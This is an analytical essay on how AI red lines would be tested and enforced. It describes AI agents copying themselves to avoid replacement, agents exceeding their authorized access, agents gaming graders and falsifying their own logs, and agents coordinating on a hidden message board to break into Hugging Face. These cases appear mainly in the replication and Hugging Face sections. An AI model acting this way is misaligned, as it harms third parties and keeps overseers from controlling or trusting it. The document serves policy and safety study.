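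The Global Call's organizers were still working on similar problems after the launch. Their research plans in 2025 included using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, creating a public tracker of how close models were to dangerous capabilities, and developing a graded response to breaches, possibly starting with taxes. They also wanted treaty language that would let officials update the technical definitions. These ideas would provide several of the triggers that the campaign's examples lack. But the organizers presented them as future research and did not assign separate functions to bans on capabilities, behaviors and uses, so they probably had not designed the examples as layers.

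### When "can" is close to "does"

Even if the drafters did not plan layers, they weren't necessarily confused, because ordinary speech does not sharply separate what something can do from what it does. Someone who warns that a dog can bite usually means that it might bite, not just that it is physically able to.

A widely available model also soon does what it is able to do. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in one conversation out of a million and has a million conversations a day. If the conversations are independent, the chance that it does this at least once on the first day is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)<sup>1,000,000</sup>, or about 63 percent. Over five days, the chance rises to more than 99 percent. The same reasoning applies to misuse, since a model with enough customers will eventually attract one with a bad purpose.

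A drafter who bans systems that can do something, rather than banning the act itself, may be taking a reasonable shortcut, especially when a single act could be disastrous. One set of instructions for making a pathogen might be enough for an attack, and one escaped copy of a model might be hard to recall. The shortcut makes less sense for impersonation, because a chatbot that falsely claims to be human once in a million conversations does little harm, and a ban on every system that could make such a claim would cover almost all chatbots.

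The London report, for example, has two versions of its weapons item. In the main text, The Future Society describes a ban on producing instructions that could help malicious actors develop weapons. In the annex, the danger is malicious actors' use of AI systems "for their ability to provide detailed instructions", which combines a use, an ability and a behavior in one sentence. But the annex is a list of unacceptable risks, so the writers may have been describing the danger rather than drafting a second ban.

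The shortcut becomes a mistake when the two wordings would give different results for a real system. Astra can carry out serious cyberattacks, but OpenAI's safeguards might prevent it from ever doing so. A drafter who uses the two wordings interchangeably leaves whoever enforces the rule to decide whether such a model is acceptable.

The difference matters even more for models that the public cannot use. If Anthropic keeps building more capable models during its release pause and only a few supervised staff work with them, a rare dangerous act might never happen, so a ban on the act might never apply. A ban on having a model capable of the act would apply as soon as the model gained that ability.

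## What tests can and cannot show about a crossed line

The wording of a red line determines which experiment would show whether a model has a forbidden ability. Researchers have tested two of the listed hazards, self-replication and persuasion, in some detail, but a monitor who knew all their results could still be unable to say whether a system had crossed the line.

### A model that researchers told to copy itself

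In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two AI systems had crossed the red line on self-replication (Pan, Dai and colleagues, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*). They tested agents built on two freely downloadable models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The researchers told each agent to replicate itself on the device it was running on, then left it alone. A trial succeeded if a separate, working copy was running at the end. The Llama agent succeeded in 5 of 10 trials and the Qwen agent in 9 of 10, and neither ever refused.

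An escape would be much harder than this task. The agents started in a folder that held their own code and model files, on hardware with room for a second copy. They didn't have to get past any security or pay for computing power, and the researchers left tests with those obstacles to future work. Anyone can already download these two models, so one more copy adds little danger in itself.

A more basic objection is that the agents were told to replicate. The Beijing item concerns copying "without explicit human approval and assistance", and that instruction looks like explicit approval.

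This objection succeeds if the red line prohibits a behavior, because the researchers approved and even demanded the copying, so the agents did nothing forbidden. If the line prohibits a capability, the order was just a way to find out what the agents could do. They could have copied themselves just as well if the instruction had come from a thief, or from text hidden on a website, which the researchers mention as a possible trigger.

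The word "assistance" is harder to apply. Nobody helped the agents during the trials, but the researchers had prepared the machine and the files. If that counts as assistance, the experiment proves less than its title claims. Both systems seem to have crossed the line under the capability reading, at least on a machine prepared like this one, but neither seems to have crossed it under the behavior reading.

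The researchers read the red line both as a prohibition on a capability and as a prohibition on a behavior. The paper's title states that the systems "have surpassed" the red line, but in their results the researchers write that the systems "do have the capability to surpass the red line". These statements mean the same thing if the red line prohibits a capability, but if it prohibits a behavior, the title is false and the statement in the results is a warning.

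### Later tests of replication

The Fudan group soon tested many more models. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) required agents to gain access to a separate computing environment and start a copy of themselves there. Of 32 systems, 11 succeeded at least once in ten trials. One of the 11 used a model small enough to run on a personal computer.

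They also tried a scenario in which nobody mentioned replication. An agent read a notice that a new version would replace it and that the old one would be permanently shut down. The researchers asked it to keep the system running and preserve ongoing processes during the upgrade, and it copied itself to another machine. Nobody had explicitly approved the copying, so this agent more plausibly breached a behavior prohibition. But the researchers describe only one such run, and their request to keep the system running was close to a request that the agent survive.

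The same paper quotes Russell as saying a rule should forbid attempts at self-replication, "successful or otherwise", because they indicate unacceptable intent. An agent that tries to copy itself and fails would breach his rule, but under the Beijing item the failure would be evidence that the agent lacks the forbidden ability.

In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) made a more systematic study of replication that nobody had requested. They gave 21 models realistic jobs, such as keeping an online service fast as demand rose. An agent could add copies of itself to share the load, but its instructions didn't tell it to. The researchers ran ten trials per model in each setting and recorded whether the agent made more copies than the job needed.

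In the load-sharing job, agents based on Qwen 2.5 and on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 both copied themselves in every trial. The Claude agent made 20 copies in total and never more than the job required, while the Qwen agent made 66 and exceeded the requirement every time. A test that recorded only whether an agent could replicate would have given them the same score.

Even this experiment doesn't settle which agents crossed the line. Nobody explicitly approved any of the copies, so a strict ban on unapproved copying would also cover the Claude agent, which did exactly what its operator needed. The copying was also mild, since the agents used an ordinary command for adding capacity within the operator's own cluster of machines.

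In one variation, the researchers forbade the agents to use the cluster's resources, an instruction that conflicted with their job. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, stopped copying itself. The Claude Sonnet 4 agent still copied itself in every trial, although it never made more copies than necessary. Whether that was disobedience depends on which instruction it should have followed.

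*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026) weakens the objection that researchers had made copying too easy. It combines two steps that earlier work had tested separately, breaking into another machine and transferring a complete working system to it. According to the paper, Anthropic's safety policy once treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, then downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026.

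The more cautious *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) rated the quality of 19 studies. It called the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies it assessed on the subject pointed in opposite directions. This rating describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability of the danger, and covers only systems available up to mid-2025. Governments could cite either the Fudan papers or this review, depending on whether they wanted to declare the line crossed.

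### Persuasion and the two halves of one item

The Global Call's persuasion item is harder to test because it has two conditions. A system must demonstrably out-persuade human experts, and people must use it to manipulate large populations.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, provide the best evidence on the first condition. They ran four experiments with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Participants weren't told whether their partner was human.

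The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than the comparison conversations did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI systems also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with the control group, an AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

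This is strong evidence that AI is more persuasive than experts in text conversations, but the first condition is about "persuasive abilities" in general. Politicians and salespeople might do better than debaters, and people might do better face to face. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length, sent at human speed, it only tied with debaters who had extra coaching. Its effect also faded, from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. The campaign didn't specify which experts, which medium or how long the effect must last. A regulator who accepted text chats as the standard would probably find that models already on the market meet the first condition.

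Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, come closer to testing the second. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation by 0.36. On a yes-or-no policy question, these effects equal about 1 and 21 percentage points.

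The covert chatbot is a better model of manipulation than the debating AI was. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, defines persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as deceiving them. On those definitions, the Global Call's item requires a system to be skilled at persuasion but used for manipulation, and a system could be excellent at persuasion and poor at manipulation. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, instead counts deception and manipulation as part of persuasion.

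Whether an effect of 1 point would meet the second condition depends on whether "manipulate" requires success. A covert chatbot that changed the answers of 1 percent of its 50 million users would change 500,000 people's answers, which could decide a close election. If the attempt is enough, a company that secretly ran such a chatbot would meet the second condition even if the chatbot changed no one's mind.

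The two experiments also can't prove a breach when combined, because nobody compared the covert chatbot with human experts and neither team manipulated a large population.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is similarly mixed. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the persuasive power AI shows in studies has not carried over to the real world. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with the public. For someone enforcing a use prohibition, the reports about covert operations matter more than whether the operations worked.

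### The evidence each kind of prohibition needs

| Kind | Main evidence | What one positive finding shows | What negative findings leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability prohibition | Tests designed to draw out a system's best performance | The system has the ability under those conditions | A better method might succeed |
| Behavior prohibition | How often the system commits the act in realistic conditions | The system has done what it must never do | It might still do so rarely, or elsewhere |
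| Use prohibition | Instructions, contracts, payments, logs and testimony | Someone used AI for the forbidden purpose | Investigators may have missed the records |

Testers call the first kind of work elicitation. They give a model good tools, try different instructions and allow many attempts, because a less thorough test can miss an ability. The Fudan group believes this happened at OpenAI and Google, which had reported minimal replication risk for stronger models. Weaker models succeeded at replicating after the group made its agents plan further ahead. The comparison is imperfect because the companies had tested a different set of tasks and the Fudan researchers could not run the companies' closed models themselves. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a model's failure on a test as proof that it lacks the ability.

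A test can also miss an ability by chance. If an agent copies itself successfully in 5 percent of attempts, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60 percent. Some of the 21 systems that never succeeded in the 2025 Fudan tests might therefore have succeeded with more attempts.

Hackenburg and colleagues' speed limit is another example. A tester who limited the AI to human writing speed would have concluded that it was no better than a well-coached debater. The limit was reasonable for finding out why the AI won, but it would have been a mistake in a test of the AI's full ability.

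A model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans in which they told models to argue for or against conspiracy theories. Several models substantially increased people's belief in the theories, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them. This is good evidence of how GPT-5.2 behaves, but it doesn't show whether the model could persuade people if it complied.

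A test of whether an AI will do something on its own must not instruct it to do so. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the tasks don't request replication, so any decision to replicate has to come from the agent. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) similarly proposes measuring whether an AI tries to shift people's opinions in any direction when they discuss a topic with it. It also recommends following people over many conversations. Velez and colleagues followed people for weeks, but they had built the covert chatbot to persuade. Their result shows what happens when somebody builds a chatbot for that purpose, not how often an ordinary chatbot would try to persuade people unasked.

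To check whether a company had broken a use prohibition by running a covert chatbot, an investigator would want the instructions the company gave the model, the name of whoever wrote them, and the logs. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence work alongside devices that monitor AI chips. Their proposals cover projects that use thousands of chips for months, so a small propaganda operation could fall outside them.

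Baker and colleagues raise two more problems for capability tests. Inspectors must be sure that the model they test is the one the developer uses. And even if they can verify that it scored below an agreed limit, someone must still show that the limit addresses the danger that worried governments.

### Why zero violations doesn't mean never

Suppose a monitor runs an agent *n* times and sees no violation. If the chance of a violation is *p* per run, and the runs are independent, the chance of this clean record is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. That chance falls below 5 percent, for example, when *p* exceeds 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

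The Claude Sonnet 4 agent made no excess copies in ten trials of the load-sharing job. The one-sided 95 percent upper confidence limit on its rate of excess copying is therefore 1 − 0.05<sup>0.1</sup>, or about 26 percent. An agent that made excess copies in 26 percent of runs would still have about a 5 percent chance (0.74<sup>10</sup>) of making none in ten trials.

| Runs without a violation | Highest rate not ruled out | Violations in a million runs at that rate |
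|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | About 260,000 |
| 100 | 3% | About 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | About 3,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | About 1 |

More test runs without a violation lower the highest violation rate consistent with the results, but never to zero. One violation can prove that a system has broken a rule against ever doing something, but testing can't prove that it never will. Regulators could instead accept a violation rate below an agreed figure, such as one in a million, which would be practical but would turn the red line into a risk threshold.

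The calculation also assumes that the test runs resemble the agent's real work. Three million runs of the load-sharing job would reveal little about how an agent behaves when it learns it is about to be replaced. Changing one instruction cut the Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent's self-copying from every trial to none, so a rate measured under one set of instructions may be useless under another. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, the calculation would understate the risk.

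More realistic tests would help, but none of the 19 studies that Uuk and colleagues reviewed was highly realistic by their standard. They suspect that responsible researchers may never be able to run such tests for the most dangerous properties, since a fully realistic test of escape, for example, would give a system a real chance to escape. Some evidence about behavior will therefore have to come from real incidents, such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

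Inferring behavior from a successful capability test is equally wrong. The Fudan agents copied themselves when told to, which is almost no evidence of how often they would do so unprompted. The AI systems that beat the debaters had instructions to persuade. A regulator who banned systems because of these results would be enforcing a capability prohibition, even if the written rule prohibited only acts of replication or manipulation.

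## How real incidents would be judged under the lists

In July 2026, AI agents broke into another company's computers although nobody had told them to. Anyone judging the incident would have tens of thousands of the agents' messages as evidence, but the ruling would still depend on which red-line list applied.

### What happened at Hugging Face

To test how well its models could hack, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in an environment that was meant to be isolated, and asked them to break into practice software. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of the agents discovered a way to exchange messages. About 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety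 organizations.

About 95 percent of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible, so they looked for ways to fool the program grading them. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked. Hugging Face's investigation suggested that they were trying to get the test answers, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

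The known damage was limited. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. The agents then gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research systems. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI didn't know about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening.

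### A ruling under each list

| Rule | Deciding question | Likely ruling |
|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum council, on breaking into computer systems | Did an AI system enter without permission? | Breach |
| IDAIS, on cyberattacks | Could the system cause serious losses by itself? | Probably a breach |
| IDAIS, on power seeking | Did the system act to increase its power unduly? | Arguably a breach |
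| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, on cyberattacks | Did anyone release the agents, and could they disrupt critical infrastructure? | Unclear |
| The Future Society, London, on hidden communication | Was the agents' message board hidden? | Unclear |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Does the article list this practice? | No breach |

The World Economic Forum council's item is the easiest to apply, because a single unauthorized entry is enough.

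The IDAIS item on cyberattacks applies to what the system was able to do. Five datasets may not amount to serious financial losses. But by July 12 the agents held credentials for databases and cloud services in four regions, and an intruder with that much access could probably have deleted data or shut services down. A ruling that the agents had the forbidden ability would therefore depend on an estimate of the damage they could have done.

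The adjudicator would also have to decide whether the "system" is each agent or all 700 together. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents together reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. If each agent is a separate system, perhaps none of them crossed the line, but treating them as one system would mean judging something that nobody designed and that existed for only a few days.

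The IDAIS red line on power seeking may apply more directly than the one on cyberattacks. According to OpenAI, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access, credentials and information that might be useful to the group. This looks like acting to gain power, and "unduly" seems to fit because the agents had no permission to do it. The item doesn't exempt power sought for some other purpose, so it would cover this behavior even if, as a defender could argue, the agents sought power only to get a passing grade.

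The IDAIS deception item fits less well. The agents researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reviewed contained some falsified entries. A faked pass would have misled OpenAI by making its models look better at hacking than they were. The item covers that kind of error, even though the error overstates the models' danger. But the item requires a system to be able to mislead its designers consistently, and the falsified entries that the investigators found were small trials.

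Whether the Global Call's item applies depends on what "release" means. OpenAI did not publish the research model or sell access to it, so in that sense there was no release. But people also speak of an uncontrolled release when a chemical leaks from a factory, and on that reading agents that escape from a test would count. GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to classify because OpenAI had released it, but with safeguards that it switched off for the test. Hugging Face is probably not critical infrastructure, but the item concerns what the agents could disrupt, so their actual target doesn't determine whether the item applies.

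The London experts' list does not ban cyberattacks, but it does forbid models to develop or use hidden communication channels. The agents used an unauthorized message board in a shared software repository that OpenAI had not intended for messages. The board was not very well hidden, however, since one of OpenAI's internal teams had noticed in late May that agents were using such a board.

Prohibitions on uses hardly apply, because no person wanted to break into Hugging Face, and Article 5 of the EU's AI Act does not list hacking among its banned practices. Developers' separate duty under EU law to report serious incidents would be more relevant.

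### When the breach occurred

The date matters because it determines who could have prevented the breach and what they knew. OpenAI's timeline offers several candidates.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What an adjudicator could date from it |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown, during training | The research model becomes able to carry out such attacks. | Breach of a capability prohibition |
| May 12 | An agent leaves a message for other agents. | Breach of a ban on hidden communication, if this counts as hidden |
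| June 26 | Agents gain administrator access to OpenAI's software repository. | Breach of a ban on break-ins, if the developer's own systems count |
| July 9 | An agent takes control of part of an application on Modal, a cloud platform. | First break-in at another company in the timeline |
| July 11 | Agents run code on Hugging Face's servers. | Start of the deeper intrusion at Hugging Face |

Nobody can date the breach of a capability prohibition precisely, because nobody tested the model at the moment it gained the ability. OpenAI ran the July evaluation partly to find out what its models could do. Under a strict capability prohibition, the company would have learned from a successful test that it was already in breach.

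Under a behavior prohibition, OpenAI would have until the first forbidden act to intervene, and that act came earlier than the public story suggests. If agents crossed the line on June 26 by taking over one of OpenAI's own systems, the company had two weeks to stop them before they reached anyone else. It opened a security incident on July 5, after heavy agent activity caused an outage. Staff closed some of the routes, rebuilt the repository and resumed the evaluations. The people in charge of that response had not understood why the messages or the internet access mattered.

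### Whether permission to test excuses the act

KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, points out that the models were told to hack, but not to break into another company's servers. The permission was even narrower. According to Wijk and colleagues, each agent was instructed to attack its practice target through one specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail.

Even a broader instruction from OpenAI would not have authorized the intrusion into Hugging Face's computers, because OpenAI can't give permission to enter somebody else's systems. Hugging Face could have given permission but had not, and credentials left exposed on the internet don't amount to consent. Whether the attack on OpenAI's own systems was authorized is less obvious, because a company may invite agents to break into its network as an exercise.

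The agents also gave each other permission. In one case, an agent paused after writing in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorization and continued. Rules that make an exception for approved acts should therefore specify whose approval counts. The IDAIS item on replication at least requires human approval.

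Testing also explains why some of the safeguards were missing. Evaluators have to remove the protections that make a model refuse if they want to know what it can do, and OpenAI gave this as its reason for reducing safeguards in the evaluation. But that reason doesn't explain why OpenAI wasn't running its monitors of agents' written reasoning during the evaluation. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face's systems. An adjudicator could accept the reduced safeguards as part of the test but reject that justification for the missing monitoring.

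### Whether one act proves a lasting ability

A successful attack proves that the agents could carry it out in those circumstances. Some of those circumstances were unusual, since the agents had large reasoning budgets, a shared repository that let them communicate, and access to exposed credentials. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure during the same evaluation. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT.

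That reduction matters a great deal under a behavior prohibition, though a rate 100 times lower is still not zero. It probably doesn't matter under a capability prohibition, because somebody can run the same model outside ChatGPT's software without the protections.

Other evidence suggests the ability did not depend on one lucky find. On July 8, the day OpenAI finished rebuilding its repository, agents got back onto the internet by another route. They also found previously unknown flaws in both companies' systems. This is relevant to the Global Call's newer wording on agents that exploit flaws faster than defenders can repair them, but evidence from two companies over a few weeks is too limited to show that agents do so consistently.

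The question would be hard to settle with a new experiment because OpenAI has quarantined the research model, and Wijk and colleagues could not run it. Quarantine is a sensible precaution, but it means that any dispute about the model's abilities would probably have to be judged from old records. If the rule forbids keeping a dangerous system as well as building one, keeping the quarantined copy might itself be a breach.

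The number of attackers isn't a simple measure of propensity either. Of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, more than 90 percent quickly joined in. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never used the board. If the total was 20,000, the 700 attackers were 3.5 percent of them. Both percentages are useful, because the first describes agents that encountered the group and the second describes agents in general. Some agents read the board, described the attack as unethical and left. Their restraint doesn't affect whether a behavior prohibition was breached, because one agent's act is enough to breach it.

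### Nineteen events in ten runs

The UK AI Security Institute's evaluations raise a different problem, because the institute tests models that other organizations build. Schwab and colleagues cite nineteen unsanctioned actions from ten evaluation runs, but it is unclear from these totals whether the actions came from every run or from only one or two.

Before counting breaches, an adjudicator would have to examine each action. An agent that entered a stranger's server would breach the World Economic Forum council's item, while one that sent a stranger an unwanted email might not breach anything on any list. The adjudicator would then have to decide who was responsible, which the wording "No AI system may" doesn't specify. The developer built the model, but the institute chose the task, the tools and the level of internet access. The institute is also part of the British government, so a British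 regulator would be judging an experiment run by its own government.

Under some incident rules, a series of minor events could warn of a serious one without triggering any legal duty. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of incident rules in California and the EU that found no duty to report near misses and no mechanism for combining related incidents that individually fall below the reporting threshold. They found the same gaps in the jurisdictions they studied.

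### What California is asking a court to decide

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under two laws that were not written for AI. One prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other covers public nuisances, which Xinhua describes as interferences with rights shared by a community or a large number of people. No court has been asked whether OpenAI crossed a red line.

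The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* bases its claims on OpenAI's conduct. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards. On this theory, OpenAI could lawfully have built the same model and tested it in a secure environment, whereas a capability prohibition would have forbidden the model itself.

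The claim about misleading statements depends on what OpenAI had promised. A company that never promised strict containment might escape that claim after an identical attack, though it could still face the nuisance claim. A red line would apply regardless of what the company had told its customers.

OpenAI's defense would also carry less weight under a red line. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes a spokesperson who said the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* gives this some support, reporting that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. Other companies' practice is relevant if a judge has to decide what precautions were reasonable,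 though it may only show that the whole industry is careless. Under an absolute prohibition, OpenAI could not excuse its conduct by showing that competitors had done the same.

Even the number of violations is open to argument. The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and the complaint names two OpenAI entities. The penalty would be $5,000 if the whole attack counted as one violation, or $3.5 million if each of the 700 agents counted separately (700 × 2 × $2,500). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, which would add up to at least $400,000 at one violation per incident. The state also wants orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from them. These orders probably matter more than the penalties, which would be small for a company of OpenAI's size.

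### Who establishes the facts

The accounts already conflict on how OpenAI learned of the attack. OpenAI writes that its own monitoring raised an alert on July 19, that its investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and that it then notified Hugging Face. The complaint states that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. The difference bears on how well OpenAI was supervising its agents, which is central to the state's case.

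The outside investigation can't resolve this, because it didn't cover OpenAI's detection and response. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. They left out whether the behavior was part of a broader pattern, how it arose in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, all of which someone ruling on a lasting ability or propensity would need to know.

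The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. They accepted no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by their estimate. There was too much material to read, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to analyze it. They warn that these agents made errors and may have described the attackers too charitably.

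Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, and OpenAI invited them back twice to examine more data. But they still had access only because the company they were investigating chose to grant it. One reader, commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, required by law if necessary.

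Public authorities have stronger powers, but they are investigating under different laws. In August, the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), from a group of state attorneys general, cited possible violations of consumer-protection and data-privacy law and asked OpenAI to preserve its records. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a separate subpoena. California served a subpoena in September and has complained that it received mostly public information and redacted messages. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents.

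### When the developer cannot see the use

OpenAI had records of what its agents did, but a developer that sells a model to an army or an intelligence agency may have no record of what the model does. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War as a sign of progress. The dispute was over two limits on use, one on mass domestic surveillance and one on fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic refused to drop either. But keeping a restriction in a contract doesn't establish who decides whether the customer has broken it.

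Suppose a defense department accepts the restrictions and runs the model on a classified network that the developer can't inspect. An analyst searches the location records of five million residents to find 40 suspects. The department could call this a targeted search because it was looking for 40 people, while the developer could call it mass surveillance because the model processed the movements of five million. However, the developer would not know about the search unless somebody told it, so in practice the department would decide for itself whether the search was allowed.

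The restriction on weapons is open to the same kind of argument. If an officer approves a list of targets and a drone later chooses when and where to attack them, the department could argue that the approval counts as human control. A critic could reply that nobody reviewed the actual attack. Even if both sides had complete logs and agreed on every fact, they might still disagree about whether the weapon was fully autonomous.

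A developer in this position could train the model to refuse surveillance work, which would turn a limit on use into a limit on behavior. That would work even on a network the developer can't see. But a model that receives a table of numbered phones may be unable to tell whether their owners are residents, foreign soldiers or invented people in a training exercise. The developer could also refuse to supply the next model, which would pressure the customer but wouldn't show whether a breach had occurred.

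An auditor with a security clearance could inspect the logs for both sides if the contract gave them access and the power to decide. This seems the most promising arrangement for a single contract, but it is much harder to apply to a promise between governments because a state would have to let outsiders examine its secret intelligence work.

### Settling vague terms case by case

Lawyers might reply that legislators often write vague rules and leave courts to give them meaning. "Unfair" business practices and "public nuisance" are at least as vague as "uncontrolled release", and California is relying on both. After ten rulings on escaped agents, developers would have a fairly good idea of what counts as a release. Drafters who tried to settle every case in advance would probably get many wrong.

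This is a good defense of imprecise wording, but it works only if somebody has the authority to make the rulings. No court or tribunal interprets the scientists' statements or the campaign lists. A California judge can decide whether OpenAI created a public nuisance, but that decision won't establish what the scientists in Beijing meant by an ability to cause serious losses.

The Global Call acknowledges that there is "no single global authority for AI". Under the treaty it proposes, an independent body would oversee implementation. Technical inspectors could establish that agents had escaped from a test, but the campaign doesn't specify which body would make the final decision on whether the escape was a release.

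The campaign's best precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose verification body has overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 metric tonnes of declared chemical weapons. Inspectors knew what to look for because states that joined the convention had to declare their stockpiles. AI developers have no comparable international duty to declare dangerous models or incidents. Institutes that test models could supply some of the evidence, but Schwab and colleagues found that governments had given almost none of the evaluation bodies in their sample the power to act on their findings.

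Deciding case by case also requires a first case that does tolerable harm. The Hugging Face incident did fairly little, and a tribunal could have used it to define several terms before anything worse happened. For engineered pandemics, the first case might be the disaster that the red line was supposed to prevent.
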